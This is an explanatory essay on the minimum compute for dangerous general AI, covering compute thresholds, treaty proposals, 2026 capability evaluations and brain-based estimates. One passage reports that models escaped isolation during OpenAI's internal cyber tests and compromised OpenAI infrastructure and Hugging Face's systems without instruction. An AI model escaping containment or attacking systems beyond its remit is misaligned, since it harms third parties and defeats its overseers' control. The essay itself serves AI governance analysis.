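# Lower bounds on the compute needed for dangerous general AI

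## What is being estimated, and what an upper or lower bound would show

The minimum compute for a dangerous general AI is the least computing power with which anyone could build or run such a system, by any method, known or unknown. "Compute" means the arithmetic that computers do to train or use an AI model, and also the hardware that does it. For now, "dangerous general AI" loosely means a system with broad abilities that could cause a catastrophe. Nobody knows the minimum. Estimates draw on neuroscience, physics and recent AI development, and they differ by many orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

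The number matters because several plans for controlling advanced AI work by regulating chips. Training the strongest models takes very large numbers of specialised chips, and governments can count chips and inspect data centres far more easily than they can police ideas. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty under which states would ban training runs above a set amount of compute and gather AI chips into monitored sites. According to the think tank IFP, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government in July 2026 to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research.

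A limit on compute works only while a dangerous model takes more compute than an unmonitored group can get. Better methods keep lowering the amount needed. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that if one consumer graphics chip were ever enough, control through compute would probably be infeasible. Whether methods can improve that far depends on the minimum compute a dangerous model would need under any method.

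### The units

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on two numbers stored in a form like scientific notation. FLOP/s is the number of such operations per second. The Institute for Law & AI's article *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* likens an amount of compute to the distance a car has travelled; FLOP/s is then the car's speed. Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip, has a top speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. At that speed, it would do about 3 × 10²² FLOP in a year. Real training runs never reach a chip's top speed. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that developers mostly get between 15% and 35% of it.

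A model consists largely of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that V4-Pro, the Chinese company DeepSeek's largest 2026 model, has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for any one token. Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, covered 33 trillion tokens. These figures are enough for two rough calculations.

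For each token, each active parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. The usual convention, which *Trajectory-Level Speculation with Semantic Verification for Tool-Using Agents* (2026) also follows, counts the pair as two FLOP. So the running compute of V4-Pro is about 2 × 49 billion, or 10¹¹ FLOP per token. Training costs roughly three times as much per token, because the computer must also work out which way to nudge each parameter:

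training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens = 6 × (4.9 × 10¹⁰) × (3.3 × 10¹³) ≈ 10²⁵ FLOP

One H100 would need about 300 years for that at top speed, and 900 to 2,000 years at the rates Denain and Wu assume. Both sums are approximate and leave out the work of comparing each token with earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text. The second also leaves out everything DeepSeek did after pretraining. For scale, the largest training run in Epoch AI's summary of its research is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Later models have probably used more, since the compute behind leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*.

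Developers judge pretraining by its loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. In bits, the measure has a simple reading: a loss of 3 bits per token means that the model is on average as unsure as someone guessing among eight equally likely tokens, and 2 bits means four. Scaling laws are formulas, fitted to past runs, that relate loss to training compute. A common form is

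L(C) = E + A × C^(−α)

where C is training compute, E is the part of the loss that no amount of compute would remove, and A and α come from the fit. If α were 0.05, ten times the compute would take away about 11% of the removable loss. The curve is smooth, but abilities can arrive in jumps. During the development of GPT-3, *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recounts, models scored close to zero on arithmetic until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, and then improved sharply. Some researchers put such jumps down to the way tests award marks. Either way, a formula that predicts loss does not by itself predict when a model becomes dangerous.

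Effective compute accounts for better methods by multiplying training compute by the gain in efficiency over some reference method. For example, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), published later than the V4-Pro paper, describes a model with 16 billion parameters active while it writes, trained on 45 trillion tokens. The same calculation gives about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Before any further training, this model is comparable to V4-Pro in knowledge, reasoning and coding. So the newer method, which includes better training data, was a little over twice as efficient, and the two runs had about the same effective compute.

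### Enough, necessary, and likely by a given date

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020), a study for the foundation Open Philanthropy, offers a useful comparison for this subject. Someone wants to build a brick bridge over a river and wonders whether there are enough bricks. If a bridge already standing there contains 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 are enough, and the minimum needed is at most that number. The count doesn't show how much lower the minimum might be, because the builders may have used more bricks than they needed.

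A single working example sets an upper bound on the minimum compute, because it shows that a given amount is enough. The human brain is such an example for general intelligence. If a certain number of FLOP/s would suffice to do what the brain does, the minimum for running a system with human abilities is no higher than that. Carlsmith estimates this number but warns that none of the methods used are "direct guides to the minimum possible FLOP/s budget". With V4-Pro, DeepSeek showed that about 10²⁵ FLOP was enough for a certain level of ability. V4.1-Flash then reduced that upper bound by more than half, and nobody could have learned from V4-Pro alone that this was possible.

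A true lower bound is a claim that dangerous general AI is impossible with less than a given amount of compute. This is much harder to establish than an upper bound, because it has to cover every possible method, including those nobody has thought of. No amount of experience with existing systems can do that. Physics and mathematics sometimes can. A physical law may set the minimum energy for an operation, or a theorem may set the minimum number of steps for a problem. Carlsmith notes that it is generally easier to show that an amount is enough than to show that it is strictly necessary.

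The science a claim comes from does not determine whether it is an upper or lower bound. Carlsmith also uses physics to set an upper bound on the computing power needed to match the brain, by combining a physical limit on energy use with the brain's energy budget.

There is one serious suggestion that the brain might also be evidence about the lower bound. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, told Carlsmith that for at least some tasks the brain's methods are probably close to the most efficient possible, and take up most of its resources. For those tasks, the minimum compute needed would be close to what the brain uses. Carlsmith did not investigate the idea. Even if it is right, it could support a limit on chips only if it held for the particular abilities that make an AI dangerous.

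Trends support a different sort of claim, a forecast of what people will achieve by a given date. The best guess in Epoch AI's newsletter is that the training compute needed for a fixed level of capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold. This trend does not give a lower bound. At tenfold a year, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would shrink to a single FLOP in 25 years, which is absurd. The decline must therefore slow at some point, but extending the trend will not show where. A minimum also does not ensure that anyone will get near it, because the method that needs the least compute may stay undiscovered for centuries.

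Much of the confusion in debates about AI and computing power comes from substituting one of these claims for another. Some people treat the brain's computing power as the minimum AI needs, as if no design could need less. Others treat the date when hardware matches the brain as the date when AI will arrive. Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil made well-known forecasts of when hardware would reach that level. Both recognized the obvious objection that a powerful enough computer is useless without the right software, and they offered further arguments, so the fault lies mainly with readers who remember the forecasts but ignore those arguments. Carlsmith says explicitly that even correct brain estimates would not imply human-level AI "anytime soon".

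Regulators would make a similar error if they treated anything below 10²⁵ FLOP as safe because every impressive model so far had taken more. That figure describes current methods and will become outdated as they change. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* therefore recommends using a threshold as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, and having a way to update it. People also commonly make the opposite error of treating the lack of a proven lower bound as evidence that the minimum is tiny. Nobody has proved that a pocket calculator could not run a dangerous AI, but that is no reason to expect that one could.

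Suppose a treaty bans training runs above some amount of compute. If a lower bound on the compute needed for dangerous general AI were above that limit, no covert run below the limit could ever produce it. If an upper bound were below the limit, the treaty would fail to prevent such AI once someone found the right method, and only a forecast could suggest how long that might take.

### Training, running, discovering and copying

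A bound also has to specify whether it applies to producing a model or to using it, because the two take very different amounts of compute. By the calculations above, training V4-Pro took as much compute as having it process 10¹⁴ tokens, which would take one copy about 160,000 years at 20 tokens a second. In an older example from Carlsmith, the image classifier ResNet-152 needed about 10¹⁰ FLOP to label a picture and about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times more. An estimate of the brain's FLOP/s is therefore relevant to how much compute an AI needs to run, but doesn't settle how much is needed to produce one.

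Running a model can take little arithmetic but a lot of memory. At 20 tokens a second, V4-Pro needs about 2 × 10¹² FLOP/s, a five-hundredth of an H100's top speed, yet its parameters would not fit in that chip's memory. Carlsmith's estimates assume that memory and communication are adequate. In practice, a few chips are enough. Barnett contrasts the 10,000 or 100,000 chips that may go into training a leading model with the single small cluster that can run it. The total compute needed to run a model grows with the number of users. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its compute in 2025 roughly evenly between R&D and running models for users.

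Discovering the method also takes compute, which the usual figures leave out because "training compute" normally means the final run alone. The EU's AI Act is an exception, since it also counts compute used to generate artificial training data and for later fine-tuning. GPT-5 took less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks that developing it probably took more once the experiments are included. According to Denain and Wu, final runs made up 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024, and over roughly comparable periods 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese firms. These are shares of money, not of FLOP. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so final runs may account for a larger share of FLOP.

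A company that already knows what works can in theory skip much of this searching. If so, followers should put a larger share of their research compute into final runs. MiniMax fits that prediction but Z.ai does not, and Denain and Wu rightly decline to conclude much from three companies. The distinction between search and final runs still matters for the minimum. Carlsmith separates the compute that would suffice for a task from the compute that would suffice given a realistic way of finding a system that can do it. A low-compute recipe may exist that only an enormous search would find. Once someone publishes it, though, the next user needs only the compute for the final run.

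Copying a finished model takes almost no compute. Barnett notes that the parameters of the top open models take up about one terabyte, which a fast home connection can transfer in two or three hours. (Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs, lies somewhere between copying and training.) Ordinary training leaves many copies spread over many chips, and nobody has yet found a way to prove to an outsider that all of them are gone. Someone who steals a model, or downloads it after its release, needs only enough compute to run it, so the minimum training compute doesn't apply to them.

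## Which capability counts as dangerous general AI

The minimum compute depends on what the system must be able to do. Helping a novice with a biological weapon may take far less compute than outthinking every human institution at once, and people who argue about "dangerous AI" often have different capabilities in mind. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), 166 experts surveyed in late 2024 were also divided over how to set thresholds and what role training compute should play, though they generally agreed that different types of threshold should serve different purposes.

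### Five candidate thresholds

The lowest threshold commonly proposed is serious help with a mass-casualty weapon or a major cyberattack. State laws in California (SB 53) and New York (the RAISE Act) set the scale of harm at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. Most developers instead describe what a model can do, and for whom. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball et al., 2026) collects the companies' wording. Anthropic has one threshold for helping people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons, and a higher one for helping expert-backed teams to cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. OpenAI's top cybersecurity rating, "Critical", applies to a model that can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help, or that can devise and carry out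 a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

Automating AI research does no direct harm, but it could bring much stronger systems sooner and leave people understanding less of how they came about. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to reach the research threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. One is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a doubling of the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much improvement as two years would have at the baseline rate. AI has to be a plausible cause of a substantial part of the doubling, and further acceleration has to look likely. Doubling the pace takes more than doubling the output per researcher, because progress also depends on other inputs, such as the supply of chips for experiments.

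An AI that matches one human expert in every field can do any intellectual job about as well as a competent specialist. Many people mean roughly this by "artificial general intelligence". This is already more than any person can do, since nobody is an expert in contract law, virology and compiler design at once.

A system matches a large organisation of experts if it can do what thousands of specialists do together over months or years, such as developing a vaccine or building a leading AI model. Organisations achieve things that none of their members could alone, partly because members divide the work and catch each other's mistakes.

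A system outmatches humanity if it could prevail over all people and institutions combined. Such a system is usually called a superintelligence, and the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose is aimed at this threshold. A superintelligence could be dangerous even if no human had bad intentions. Scher and colleagues list the risk that one whose goals differ from ours causes human extinction.

Some of these thresholds imply others. Any system that can outmatch humanity can also do the work of a large organisation, and any system that can do that work in every field can help with a weapon. In these cases, the minimum compute for the easier threshold cannot be higher than the minimum for the harder one. Other thresholds do not imply each other, since a model could be an outstanding AI researcher and a poor chemist.

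### Models that lead to dangerous models

Barnett, writing in August 2026, draws the line more widely. A system counts as "catastrophically dangerous" if it meets any one of four conditions:

- it can directly cause catastrophic harm;
- it can substantially help to develop systems that can;
- someone could modify it so that it causes such harm;
- someone could modify it so that it helps to develop such systems.

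A wider definition can lower the minimum but never raise it. Let M(D) be the least training compute with which anyone could produce a system in class D, and let D₁ to D₄ be the systems that meet each of the four conditions. Then

M(D₁ or D₂ or D₃ or D₄) = the smallest of M(D₁), M(D₂), M(D₃), M(D₄) ≤ M(D₁)

As a hypothetical example, suppose a directly catastrophic system needs at least 10²⁶ FLOP, a capable AI researcher needs 10²⁵, and a model that someone could turn into such a researcher needs 3 × 10²⁴. The minimum is then 10²⁶ FLOP if only direct harm counts, but about thirty times lower, at 3 × 10²⁴, by Barnett's definition.

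The lower figure suits Barnett's purpose of keeping governments able to restrain AI later. A model that can automate research could find more efficient methods just by running on chips that a limit on training does not cover. But a catastrophe would take more than 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, because the model would still have to do the research and somebody would still have to train its successor. The whole process could easily take more compute than training a dangerous model directly.

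The conditions about modification mainly affect how much credit a developer gets for safeguards. Companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but someone who has the parameters can often undo this with a little further training. Under Barnett's definition, a model that refuses to help with a weapon still counts as dangerous if it would help after that further training.

Read literally, these conditions set no lower bound, because someone could "modify" a network of random numbers into a dangerous model by training it from scratch. The definition needs a limit on how much further training counts as modification, such as a small fraction of the original model's training. "Substantially help" has a similar problem, since ordinary coding assistants already help AI researchers. Barnett admits that nobody knows how to measure whether a given system could set off catastrophically dangerous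 development on its own. *Article II*, the definitions section of a draft treaty against superintelligence, handles the difficulty by regulating activities. It defines dangerous activities as those that substantially increase the risk of a superintelligence, including early steps, and later articles name the specific activities.

### A narrow tool, one copy and a thousand copies

AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, according to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023). That is a hundred-thousandth of the figure for DeepSeek's V4-Pro. The paper warns that similar design tools could play a crucial role in developing biological weapons. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that some systems might have dangerous capabilities despite scoring poorly on general tests. If tools like these counted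 as dangerous general AI, the minimum might be too low to be worth arguing about.

They are not general, however, and this limits the danger as well as the label. Anterola and colleagues model a biological attack as a series of stages that must all succeed, so the chance of success is a product:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₆

If each of six stages succeeds half the time, an attempt succeeds about 1.6% of the time. A perfect design tool that makes one stage certain raises this to 3.1%. A general assistant that raises every stage from 50% to 80% raises it to 26%. These numbers are only illustrative, and the last one overstates the assistant's effect, because several stages depend on materials and laboratory skill that a language model cannot supply. Still, some help with every stage can matter more than perfect help with one. A narrow tool may deserve strict regulation, but the compute used to build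 it is weak evidence of the minimum needed for dangerous general AI.

A model that matches a human expert in every field but runs as a single copy at human speed would add one unusually versatile worker to a world of eight billion people. The world already has many experts, some of them malicious, and has mostly coped. It is hard to see why the model would cause a catastrophe unless it could improve itself or spread.

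A thousand fast copies of the same model may be dangerous even if a single copy is harmless, and the training compute is the same in both cases. V4-Pro can be used to estimate the compute needed to run them, though this does not imply that it is an expert in every field. One copy writing 20 tokens a second needs about 2 × 10¹² FLOP/s. A thousand copies, each fifty times faster, need about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the peak speed of 100 H100 chips. In practice they would need several times as many chips, because writing text uses chips inefficiently. The group would write as much text in a year as 50,000 copies at the slower speed.

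Anterola and colleagues have a formula for misuse that makes the point more general. The expected harm from one kind of attack is

E = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts per year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds and h is the harm done by each success. Extra copies can raise N even if P and h stay the same. Anterola and colleagues add that once AI systems attack on their own at machine speed, the number of attempts may no longer depend on how many human attackers there are. They also multiply the harm by a factor for how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for ordinary public access through the developer's servers, and it can be higher when anyone can download the parameters. How dangerous a model is therefore depends partly on who can run it and on how many chips.

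It is debatable whether a thousand copies of a model amount to an organisation. Copies share the same blind spots, so they may fail to catch each other's errors. Much of an organisation's work also depends on waiting for experiments, suppliers or customers, which faster thinking doesn't speed up. If these problems are minor, the difference between a harmless expert and a formidable organisation is mostly the amount of compute used to run the model. Otherwise, matching an organisation takes a better model and perhaps more training compute.

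### Absolute and relative danger

A capability is dangerous in the absolute sense if it is enough to cause great harm whatever capabilities other people have, and in the relative sense if it is enough only when defenders have nothing better. Hacking tools from twenty years ago, for example, are mostly harmless against an up-to-date computer because defenses have improved.

Pilz and colleagues explain why this could matter as AI gets cheaper. They model performance as a function of the money spent on training compute. As chips and methods improve, a given level of performance costs less, so more people can reach it (the access effect), and a given budget buys more performance (the performance effect). Suppose a leading company spends $1 billion and a small group spends $1 million, and efficiency then rises tenfold. The group can now get what $10 million used to buy, but the company is still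 ahead because it can get what $10 billion would have bought.

On this account, those who spend the most generally discover a dangerous capability first and have some time before others can reproduce it. They could use that time to find and fix software flaws that weaker models would later exploit. If they fix the flaws fast enough, a capability that was once dangerous becomes only a nuisance. The level of capability that counts as dangerous then rises over the years, and the minimum compute needed to reach it may rise as well.

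The argument holds only if the leaders keep improving, which they can't do once they reach a task's ceiling. Pilz and colleagues give the example of programs that read handwritten digits. These have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so no one can gain much of a lead. Leaders could still run more copies than anyone else. Defenders also have to use their advantage while it lasts. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a set of policy proposals on cybersecurity, describes the present as a "defender's window" that will probably be brief. A treaty that froze the strongest models would let weaker ones catch up with the defence.

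A more basic reply is that some attacks keep their advantage however good the defence becomes. Pilz and colleagues themselves say that even a very capable protein predictor may not easily find cures for toxic agents that a somewhat weaker model designed. The attacker needs only one agent that works, while the defenders must identify it and then find, test, manufacture and distribute a treatment in time. A better model speeds up only some of these steps.

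Cybersecurity looks more favourable to the defence, since a software company can send a fix to millions of machines in a day, but some harm may remain. Anterola and colleagues estimate that open access to the most advanced models would add about $68 billion a year to the damage from cybercrime if defenders made no use of AI. Nearly three-quarters of this comes from common crimes such as phishing. If better defence prevented all of these, more skilled attacks would still add about $18 billion a year. These amounts are unreliable because the inputs are largely the researchers' own guesses, but they illustrate how a defence could stop most attacks and still miss the worst ones.

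Whether a danger is best treated as absolute or relative depends on the capability threshold. Help with biological weapons is close to an absolute danger, so the minimum compute for it stays fixed while the compute needed for training falls towards that minimum. The danger from help with cyberattacks is more relative. Outmatching humanity is relative by definition, because people who have strong AI of their own are harder to outmatch.

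### Where the models of 2026 stand

At least one developer considers its highest threshold for cyberattack capability crossed. In September 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical", the first of its models to receive that rating. OpenAI based the decision on expert-led testing. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that the model found unknown flaws in a web browser and in the core of an operating system, and built working attacks on them.

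The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, then ran its own test on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it without human help in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed each time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs, at a median cost of $168. As recently as April, the best result had been Claude Mythos Preview's success against a small, weakly defended network.

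AISI believes the results support the "Critical" rating for both models. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start. The test is therefore better evidence of what the models can do than of what a member of the public could do with them. OpenAI reports that its models also attacked real systems during internal cyber tests with reduced safeguards, escaping their isolation and compromising parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face.

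Whether a model has officially crossed a capability threshold also depends on its developer. In April 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 "High" for cybersecurity, one level below "Critical". The model had completed AISI's earlier network test in two of ten attempts. Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten that month, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold, so the result had no effect under that policy. Anterola and colleagues cite these two cases to argue for common thresholds across developers.

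For weapons, the companies have acted mostly out of caution. In May 2025, Anthropic provisionally declared that Claude Opus 4 had crossed its lower chemical and biological threshold, and OpenAI treated GPT-5 as "High" in biology without definitive evidence that it had reached that level. When Anthropic released Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it said the model did not pass the higher threshold. But it conceded that on a literal reading of its wording, "many models already" give significant help to people working on new weapons, and said it would probably revise that wording.

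Anthropic stated in a financial filing of 10 November 2026 that it had met its threshold for AI research. It based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expects from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the company had said that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it called the judgment uncertain. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as a year earlier (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that the company had already met the threshold by July, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models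 at that time was low. A company can evidently meet a warning threshold well before its models can cause a catastrophe.

Anthropic also judged that Mythos 5.2 did not seem close to replacing all of the company's research staff. A model that matched an expert in every field could do their jobs, at least if it were cheap enough to run. So by Anthropic's account, Mythos 5.2 has probably not reached the expert threshold either, or any above it.

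### What existing models show about the minimum

Once a model has crossed a threshold, its training compute is an upper bound on the minimum compute needed to cross it. If OpenAI's rating is right, GPT-6 Astra's training compute is such a bound for major cyberattacks. There appears to be no public estimate of the compute used to train GPT-6 Astra or Mythos 5.2. Pilz and colleagues observed in 2023 that leading developers had become reluctant to disclose how much compute they used.

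A rough figure can come from the trend. Starting from Grok 4, released in July 2025, fourteen months of fivefold annual growth gives

5 × 10²⁶ × 5^(14/12) ≈ 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP

One H100 running at top speed would need about 100,000 years to do this. The true figure for GPT-6 Astra could be several times higher or lower, since companies do not follow the trend with every release.

The upper bound might be lower for help with biological weapons. Claude Opus 4 came out before Grok 4 and probably took less than 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Anthropic declared that it had crossed the threshold for this capability, but did so as a precaution. Precaution is a good reason to add safeguards, but an upper bound requires a model that has shown the ability.

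Anthropic's statement about AI research gives no usable bound on compute, because it concerns the pace of a whole company, which depends on its staff, its experiments and many running copies of its models. The statement is also partly based on models that do not exist yet.

These upper bounds can fall without any new training. If a test showed that V4-Pro, at about 10²⁵ FLOP, could break into Zero Energy, the upper bound for that feat would drop about 300-fold. AISI expects to test other companies' leading models. We would learn much less from a failure. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure shows that one model, made in one way, was not good enough, but a better method might have succeeded with the same compute or less.

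No existing AI provides a bound on the compute needed to match an expert in every field, match a large organisation or outmatch humanity. The human brain is the closest working example for the expert threshold.

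## The human brain as proof that general intelligence can run cheaply

A human brain uses about 20 watts, as much as a dim light bulb, and with the right education it can do chemistry, law or computer programming. People who think advanced AI could one day run on very little hardware often start from this fact. Written out in steps, their argument is:

1. The human brain produces general intelligence.
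2. It does so with a limited amount of computation, on about 20 watts.
3. A computer with the right software could do the useful part of that computation at a comparable cost.
4. So the minimum running compute for human-level intelligence is no higher than that cost.

The conclusion is an upper bound on the compute needed to run a general intelligence. It excludes the compute needed for learning, and a brain needs about two decades to learn what an adult expert knows.

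Hardly anyone disputes that brains produce general intelligence, though they depend on culture to do it. A person who grew up without language, teachers or books would invent very little. Developers already train models on the written record of human culture, so this dependence is less of a problem for the argument than it sounds. The main dispute is over how much computation a brain does and whether chips can do the same work without a large loss of efficiency.

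### Carlsmith's estimate

Carlsmith asked how many FLOP/s would be enough, given the right software, to perform any cognitive task that a brain can. The study drew on conversations with more than 30 experts, and Carlsmith summarized it in Open Philanthropy's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*.

The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons. A neuron signals by firing brief electrical pulses, or spikes, down a fibre that branches out to other neurons. The junction where a branch meets another neuron is a synapse, and a spike arriving there can make the receiving neuron more or less likely to fire. Carlsmith's main method counts these arrivals and allows some arithmetic for each one:

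10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes per second = 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ arrivals per second

10¹³ to 10¹⁵ arrivals per second × 1 to 100 FLOP = 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

One FLOP per arriving spike is enough for simple models of what a synapse does, and allowing up to 100 leaves room for complications. Carlsmith adds 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s to model whether each neuron fires, which again comes to between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for the whole brain. Some older estimates assumed a firing rate of 100 spikes a second, which would raise the count of arriving spikes at least a hundredfold.

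Brains also learn, and their cells exchange chemical and other signals besides spikes. Carlsmith thinks the compute needed for learning probably falls within the same range, but calls learning a significant source of uncertainty. The other signals probably add little to the compute needed, since they are mostly slower, less precise or rarer than spikes.

Another way to estimate the brain's compute is to take a part of the brain whose job machines can already do, and scale up. Hans Moravec put the retina at 10⁹ calculations per second, assuming it only detects edges and motion. The whole brain is 10³ to 10⁶ times larger, depending on whether one scales by mass, neurons, energy use or something else, which gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵ calculations per second. But the retina does more than Moravec assumed, such as anticipating motion. Neural networks that predict its output seem to need 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s,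 which scales to between 10¹⁶ and 10²⁰ FLOP/s for the whole brain.

A calculation based on the visual cortex gives a figure closer to the main estimate. An efficient image classifier takes about 10⁹ FLOP per picture, and people recognise roughly ten pictures a second, so matching that rate takes 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. If fully human-level recognition would take 100 times as much and uses 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain's capacity, the whole brain's capacity is 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. Carlsmith describes the inputs to this calculation as "very made-up".

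Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match the human brain, and gives less than a 10% chance that it takes more than 10²¹ FLOP/s, a ceiling suggested by the minimum energy physically required to erase information. Experts have no consensus on these estimates. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have been unusually sympathetic to low estimates.

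The central estimate of the brain's compute, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, equals the top speed of a single H100. No one person is an expert in every field, so the human example of that level of ability is a team with a specialist for each field, which might need a few hundred times as much compute. An organisation of 5,000 people would need at most 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, or 5,000 H100s at top speed. The brain gives no bound on the compute needed to outmatch humanity, since no group of people has ever done that.

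DeepSeek's V4-Pro, writing 20 tokens a second, already needs only a five-hundredth of the compute in Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain. The brain is therefore useful evidence only about abilities that no model using less compute has yet shown. If a model the size of V4-Pro ever matched a human expert, its compute would replace the brain's as the upper bound on what is needed to match one.

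### Byrnes's gaming card

*Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (Byrnes, 2023) argues for the low end of Carlsmith's range. Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, considers what it would take to run an AI that does science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann, once the method has been widely known for about three years. He gives a 75% chance that a gaming PC with one Nvidia RTX 4090, a high-end graphics card of the time, could run it at human speed. He gives an 85% chance that a gaming PC sold in 2033 could run it at least a fifth as fast as a person.

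The estimate starts from Carlsmith's count of the signals arriving at the brain's synapses each second. Byrnes thinks 10¹⁴ synapses is a much better guess than 10¹⁵, because the higher number comes from an unexplained figure in a talk and from a calculation that rounds up several times. Only certain neurons in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, have thousands of synapses each. Using the lower number gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ arriving signals per second, and Byrnes allows one FLOP for each. The RTX 4090 graphics card can do about 8 × 10¹³ FLOP/s.

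Byrnes believes the true requirement is lower still, because simulating a machine's parts takes much more computation than doing the machine's job. A laptop can multiply two numbers in a few clock cycles, but would take vastly longer to simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator doing the same multiplication. Byrnes guesses that doing the brain's job directly might take 100 times less computation than simulating its parts, but acknowledges giving no justification for that number.

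An example added in December 2025 illustrates how much more computing power a faithful imitation can need than a looser one. The Super Nintendo, a game console from 1990, ran at about 3 megahertz. One programmer's attempt to imitate it perfectly struggled to keep up on a 3-gigahertz PC, while looser imitations had run the same games well enough in the 1990s on 25-megahertz PCs, which had 1/120 of the clock speed. However, a game console is weak evidence about a brain.

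#### How much a brain has to remember

A program must also fit in memory. Byrnes originally estimated that an adult brain stores less than about 100 billion bits of learned information, or roughly 10 gigabytes. The reasoning goes through GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020:

- GPT-3's parameters could probably be compressed to about 100 gigabytes.
- The model probably holds 100 times as much vocabulary, gossip and general knowledge as any one person, so a person's share is about 1 gigabyte.
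- Perhaps a tenth of the cortex stores this kind of knowledge, so the whole cortex stores about 10 gigabytes.

As a check, someone who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would also end up with about 10 gigabytes. The card can read 10 gigabytes from its memory 100 times a second, which Byrnes thinks is plenty for thinking at human speed.

This works out to a thousandth of a bit per synapse, which seems wasteful. Byrnes replies that synapses also do the calculating, so a fact used in a thousand calculations may need a thousand synapses. In the visual cortex, many small patches must each learn how to detect an edge, whereas a computer could store that knowledge once.

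In June 2024 Byrnes called the 10-gigabyte figure "pretty shaky" and raised the limit to 100 gigabytes. A reader had brought up people with extraordinary memories, such as Kim Peek, who reportedly knew at least 9,000 books almost word for word. With good compression, those books alone would take about 3 gigabytes. Byrnes also conceded blurring the difference between how much a brain usefully stores and how much it has room for. A brain may need a lot of spare room to keep track of many unlikely ideas in case one turns out to be right.

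Byrnes left the headline probabilities unchanged, which seems too optimistic about the gaming card, with its 24 gigabytes of memory. A 100-gigabyte program would need five such cards, or would have to fetch most of its knowledge from slower memory elsewhere in the PC. Since 100 gigabytes is an upper limit, one card may still be enough, but without the margin Byrnes first claimed. Another reader objected that the estimate assumes its conclusion by taking for granted that a 2022 language model already stores everything human-level language requires, which is the hardest part of the question.

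Byrnes lists ways the estimate could be wrong by a factor of a thousand or more. He thinks the most likely is that researchers will miss some principle the brain uses to save computation and will make up for it with scale. The next most likely is a problem nobody has thought of, followed by a mistake in the memory argument that would raise the requirement to 10 or 100 terabytes. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected human-level AI to need much more compute than Byrnes did at the time. Their median estimate for five years after its first demonstration was 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, though Byrnes notes that their definition required much less than von Neumann's level of ability.

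### Yudkowsky's home computer

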